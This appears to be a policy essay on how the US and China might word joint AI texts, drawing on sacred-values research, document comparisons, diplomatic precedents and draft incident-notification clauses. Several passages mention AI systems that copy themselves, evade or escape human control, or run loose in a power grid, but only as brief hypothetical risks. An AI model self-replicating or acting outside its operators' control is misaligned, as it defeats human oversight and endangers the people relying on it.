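Some disputes involve things that people refuse to trade at any price, which psychologists call sacred values. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people with such values respond to compromise. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

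Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but only some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. They made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly four in five refugees. The researchers then randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the settler experiments, the versions were:

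- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorbs no Palestinian refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money:** The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The concession in the last version had no practical effect, because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

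Money made the deal more acceptable to people who merely had a strong preference, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger or disgust and that refugees would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters. But symbolic concessions did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would be carried out.

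In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) report interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders, who reacted to money and symbols much as the survey participants had, except that for them a symbolic concession was only enough to begin serious talks about material issues. A deputy chairman of Hamas said an apology was important, "but only as a beginning".

For AI texts, this research predicts that neither government will trade away a principle it considers part of its identity for material benefits, and that offering such a trade could do harm. A gesture that recognises the principle should help. Such principles plausibly include sovereign equality for China and, for the United States, freedom from foreign rule over American speech and companies. This is an inference, since nobody has run such an experiment on officials who negotiate about AI.

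One episode does resemble the experiment. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips, so that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chips. Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so the insult can't fully explain the regulators' response.

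Gestures are easiest to make when the two sides care about different things. Atran and Axelrod give the example of the American table tennis team's 1971 visit to China, where it lost match after match in a sport that mattered a great deal in China and very little in the United States. They add that showing respect is easy, or even possible, only if it doesn't compromise one's core values. By that standard, China's statement that it "respects" Trump's choice of the name "super intelligence" was a good symbolic concession, while an American endorsement of "global governance" would be a poor one because the administration treats rejecting it as a principle.

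The comparison with the Middle East has limits. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from the same line of research, concludes that businesslike negotiations would likely fail in intractable conflicts. But Washington and Beijing routinely bargain over soybeans, tariffs and aircraft, and they treat much of their AI dispute the same way. The research is most relevant to the few phrases that either side would refuse no matter what it was offered in return.

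### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents to find common ground between the two countries. The documents were collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models, but not international declarations, because the study focused on what each country told its domestic audience.

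The researchers read each document line by line and marked a total of 430 passages on particular risks and ways of governing AI. Two of them independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled any differences between their ratings by discussion. They called the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was agreement but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

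| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
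| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on chips and data; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. Even when they agreed on a risk, they could approach it differently. The Biden administration asked whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but treated them as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Officials from the two countries could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run different tests.

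In the study, disclosure meant developers or others giving information about AI systems to outsiders, which is different from one government calling another. The weak overlap on disclosure still matters for the incident channel, because a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. The low score for controls on chips and data is unsurprising after years of argument over export controls.

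Some of the grades rest on thin evidence. The researchers found strong agreement on consulting different groups partly because Chinese legal scholars had proposed it in draft laws that the government has not adopted. They did not formally measure how often their judgements matched. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, while most of the American ones came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

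Siddiqui and colleagues found only some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade control. A few months after they collected their documents, China's standards committee TC260 published a framework that warns of both, so agreement on dangerous capabilities has probably grown. The two governments probably agree less on bias now, since the Trump administration sees much of the work on it as ideological. The administration's 2025 plan still supports evaluations and research into how models work, so the change of president has affected those two subjects less.

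The authors recommend that governments hold talks on testing models for national security risks and on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. They would handle the reliability of commercial products separately, through technical standards bodies. Separating the two is sensible because a dispute over bioweapons tests need not delay a standard for customer service software.

Agreeing that a subject is important doesn't make it safe to work on together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, did not compare documents. They examined four areas of technical research for the risks that a rival would bring:

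- advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere
- helping the rival catch up
- revealing sensitive information
- giving the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure

They concluded that research on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, may suit rivals best. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers are more sensitive because a good test can reveal what the testers know about weapons. Comparing such tests may therefore be riskier than agreeing how to report an accident, though both would fit under the "best practices" that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes to exchange.

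Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much stronger wording than their governments have. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements, including several from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. In 2023 the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In 2024 they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Americans and Chinese can therefore agree on strong wording despite differences in language and culture, but these scientists did not have to carry out what they signed or defend it to a legislature.

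### Seven wordings, sorted

The documents that both governments have accepted make it possible to sort the most common proposals.

| Wording | Closest wording both have accepted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Accepted in this narrow form. Xi has asked for it to cover all AI, while Bessent describes an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions |
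| Incident notification | A bilateral channel for incidents (2026) | Channel accepted, duty to use it untried |
| Misuse by non-state actors | "Deliberate misuse" of new technologies, in the APEC Shenzhen Outlook (2026) | Each side has named such actors separately; a joint sentence is untried |
| Capacity building | UN resolution 78/311 (2024) | Accepted under Biden. Trump's officials have since accepted texts on "skills" and "adoption" |
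| "Democratic values" | G20 AI Principles (2019) | Accepted once, but neither side is promoting it now |
| "Unilateral coercive measures" | None on AI | The United States refuses |
| "Global governance" | The name of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | The United States refuses |

Misuse by non-state actors is the most promising of the untried wordings. Bessent wants to keep powerful models from "non-state bad actors". China's foreign ministry had already called, in its 2023 Initiative, for joint action against misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". Washington would remove "extreme forces", because American officials accuse Beijing of using such labels against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But both governments have already accepted a definition of a non-state actor in Security Council resolution 1540, which was adopted unanimously in 2004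 to keep weapons of mass destruction from such actors. It defines one as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Copying this definition would avoid a long argument because it leaves out the person's politics.

The United States seems almost certain to reject the phrase "unilateral coercive measures", but it has accepted milder wording. In the UN's 2030 Agenda, adopted in 2015, governments urged each other to avoid unilateral economic measures "not in accordance with international law". Washington could accept this because it considers its own sanctions lawful. A similar clause would give Beijing a sentence to quote without restricting US chip controls. However, the Trump administration has denounced the 2030 Agenda, and the clause may not be worth including because both governments would immediately use it against each other.

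Instead of "global governance", both governments could sign wording they already use, which describes their dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". This wording describes what officials will do and leaves open who should make the rules. China could keep promoting the UN elsewhere, but it would have to give up having Washington use its preferred phrase. That is a minor concession unless Beijing considers the phrase a matter of principle.

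Wording on human control is the hardest to choose. Xi's version is broad enough to cover a spam filter, and American officials prefer "human judgment". The two governments could gradually extend the sentence on nuclear weapons, for example to systems that detect missile launches. Each extension would mean more than the general wording but would be harder to accept, as China's refusal in September 2024 suggests.

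### A clause on incidents, drafted twice

The author wrote the drafts below to illustrate the problem, and neither government has proposed them. **Bold** marks words Washington would probably strike, *italics* mark words Beijing would probably strike, and ***bold italics*** mark words both would probably strike.

> To strengthen global governance of artificial intelligence, each government shall notify the other within 24 hours of any serious incident in which a model developed by its companies escapes human control or helps a non-state actor attack the other country. The notifying government shall name the developer and give the other government's experts access to the model.

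Washington objects to the opening because it opposes global governance and uses another name for the technology. "Shall" is also a problem, because American lawyers read it as creating a legal duty. On the final day of the Paris climate talks in December 2015, American negotiators insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" because the stronger word might have required Senate approval.

Beijing would object to the phrase "a model developed by its companies" because it would make the Chinese government responsible for whatever a stranger does with a downloaded open model. Neither government is likely to promise a call within 24 hours, since OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face case. Both would refuse to give foreign experts access.

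A version without these obstacles might read:

> Each government intends to warn the other promptly, through the channel announced in September 2026, when it learns that an advanced model could seriously harm the other country, either because the model is acting outside its operators' control or because a non-state actor is using it. Either government may also use the channel to ask about an incident, and neither a warning nor a reply implies responsibility for any harm.

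The clause says "advanced model" to avoid both names for the technology. It also avoids "safety" and "security", since *anquan* can mean either. It uses "intends to" instead of imposing a legal duty, and the commitment begins when a government learns of the danger, whoever built the model. The second sentence lets the victim call first, which Bessent's description of the channel does not include.

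The promise not to treat a call as an admission of fault may matter most. A Chinese official who reports an accident needs to know that American politicians won't present the report as a confession, and American companies would want the same protection. Psychologists call this a symbolic concession, because each side gives up little and the promise recognises both sides' wish not to be blamed.

Nuclear agreements offer precedents. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that could set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires its members, including the United States and China, to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could harm another country.

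The redraft drops the deadline, the developer's name and the technical detail, so a warning might be too vague to help. "Seriously harm" also needs a definition, which officials could put in an annex and revise as models change. Intelligence agencies may still resist, because a government sometimes learns about a foreign model by spying, and a prompt warning could reveal how it knew.

### Do the words decide anything?

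Many diplomats would say that looking for shared wording misses the point, because governments sign what suits their interests and find the words afterwards. The change of American president in January 2025 provides a rough test of this view, because some texts stayed much the same while the government changed.

The US position changed most clearly on autonomous weapons, where the United States supported one General Assembly resolution under Biden and opposed a similar one under Trump. The Trump administration also turned against the UN's AI panel, which the Biden administration had accepted in principle, and declined to endorse a REAIM text close to earlier US recommendations. China's position on the panel and the weapons resolutions did not change over the same period.

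These cases partly support the objection, since careful wording can't get a government to sign on to something it doesn't want. But they don't show that interests alone determine a government's position, if "interests" means lasting facts such as the size of the economy or the rivalry with China. Those facts changed little between the two votes on autonomous weapons. American officials' beliefs about what the country's interests required changed more, above all their belief that UN bodies threaten American innovation. Those beliefs are part of a frame in Entman's sense.

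Wording seems to matter most when a government is willing to sign but could still be put off. In 2015, the Obama administration wanted the climate agreement, but the word "shall" could have prevented it from joining. Even acceptable wording did not secure a lasting commitment, since Trump later withdrew. The two AI summits since his return offer weaker evidence that wording matters. His administration rejected the Paris AI statement and endorsed the New Delhi one, but the New Delhi text was worded differently and also asked for less.

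A related strategy is to start where interests conflict least. Before the G20 summit, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that the two sides might choose "something relatively easy" to show results and build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls. Within AI, the two governments' interests conflict much less over an incident clause than they would over a clause on chips.

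Another objection is that vague wording hides a disagreement and makes it worse later. For example, the two sides agreed on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," and within six months China's commerce ministry was citing the presidents' consensus to object to new chip controls, a complaint it could not have made if they had written nothing.

Sunstein distinguishes agreements that leave the reasons unsettled from agreements that leave the practice unsettled. Two governments can agree to set up a telephone line and know exactly what to do, even if they disagree about why. If they leave the practice vague, each will interpret it in its own favour. Countries can live with vague constitutional phrases because courts interpret them, but no court can tell Washington and Beijing what "strategic stability" requires.

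Vague wording has sometimes served the two countries well. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, each government first stated its own views separately, and the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. The wording helped the countries build relations for decades. It also led to a dispute over translation, because the Chinese text of a second communiqué in 1979 used a word (承认) that usually means "recognise". American officials insisted that the English text was binding.

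No joint text on AI has yet used the format of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, in which each government stated its own position in separate paragraphs. That format would let China record its objection to export controls and the United States its objection to global regulation, followed by the few practices they share. Readers would at least know what the governments had not agreed on. But each government would have to sign a document containing the other's criticism. So far, both have kept such criticism to their own readouts.

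Ambiguity is most dangerous when someone must act on a phrase quickly. It is less dangerous in "strategic stability", which officials can argue about for years, but "incident" needs a precise definition even if that takes longer to negotiate. A duty officer who has just learned that a runaway AI agent may be inside a Chinese power grid won't have time to debate what the word means.

The last objection is that a better text changes nothing in practice, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Washington kept tightening its chip controls after co-sponsoring China's UN resolution, and did so again just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA noted that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's readout, so the friendly wording did not address the main dispute. In the psychological research, symbolic concessions reduced anger but did not make people expect the deals to work.

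Diplomatic wording sometimes changes what governments do, though usually slowly and through people who did not write it. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Soviet leaders accepted language on human rights that they expected to ignore. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report violations, and the authorities imprisoned people for asking them to keep the commitments they had signed. Chinese activists would have far less room to use the human rights clause of resolution 78/265 this way, while American companies, journalists and legislators could more easily hold Washington to its commitments.

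A promise also has more effect when the other side can tell whether it has been kept. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a person controls an army's weapons, but a promise to report incidents is easier to check. If an American model damaged a Chinese hospital's network and Beijing later learned that Washington had known for days without telling it, the Chinese government, at least, would know the promise had been broken.
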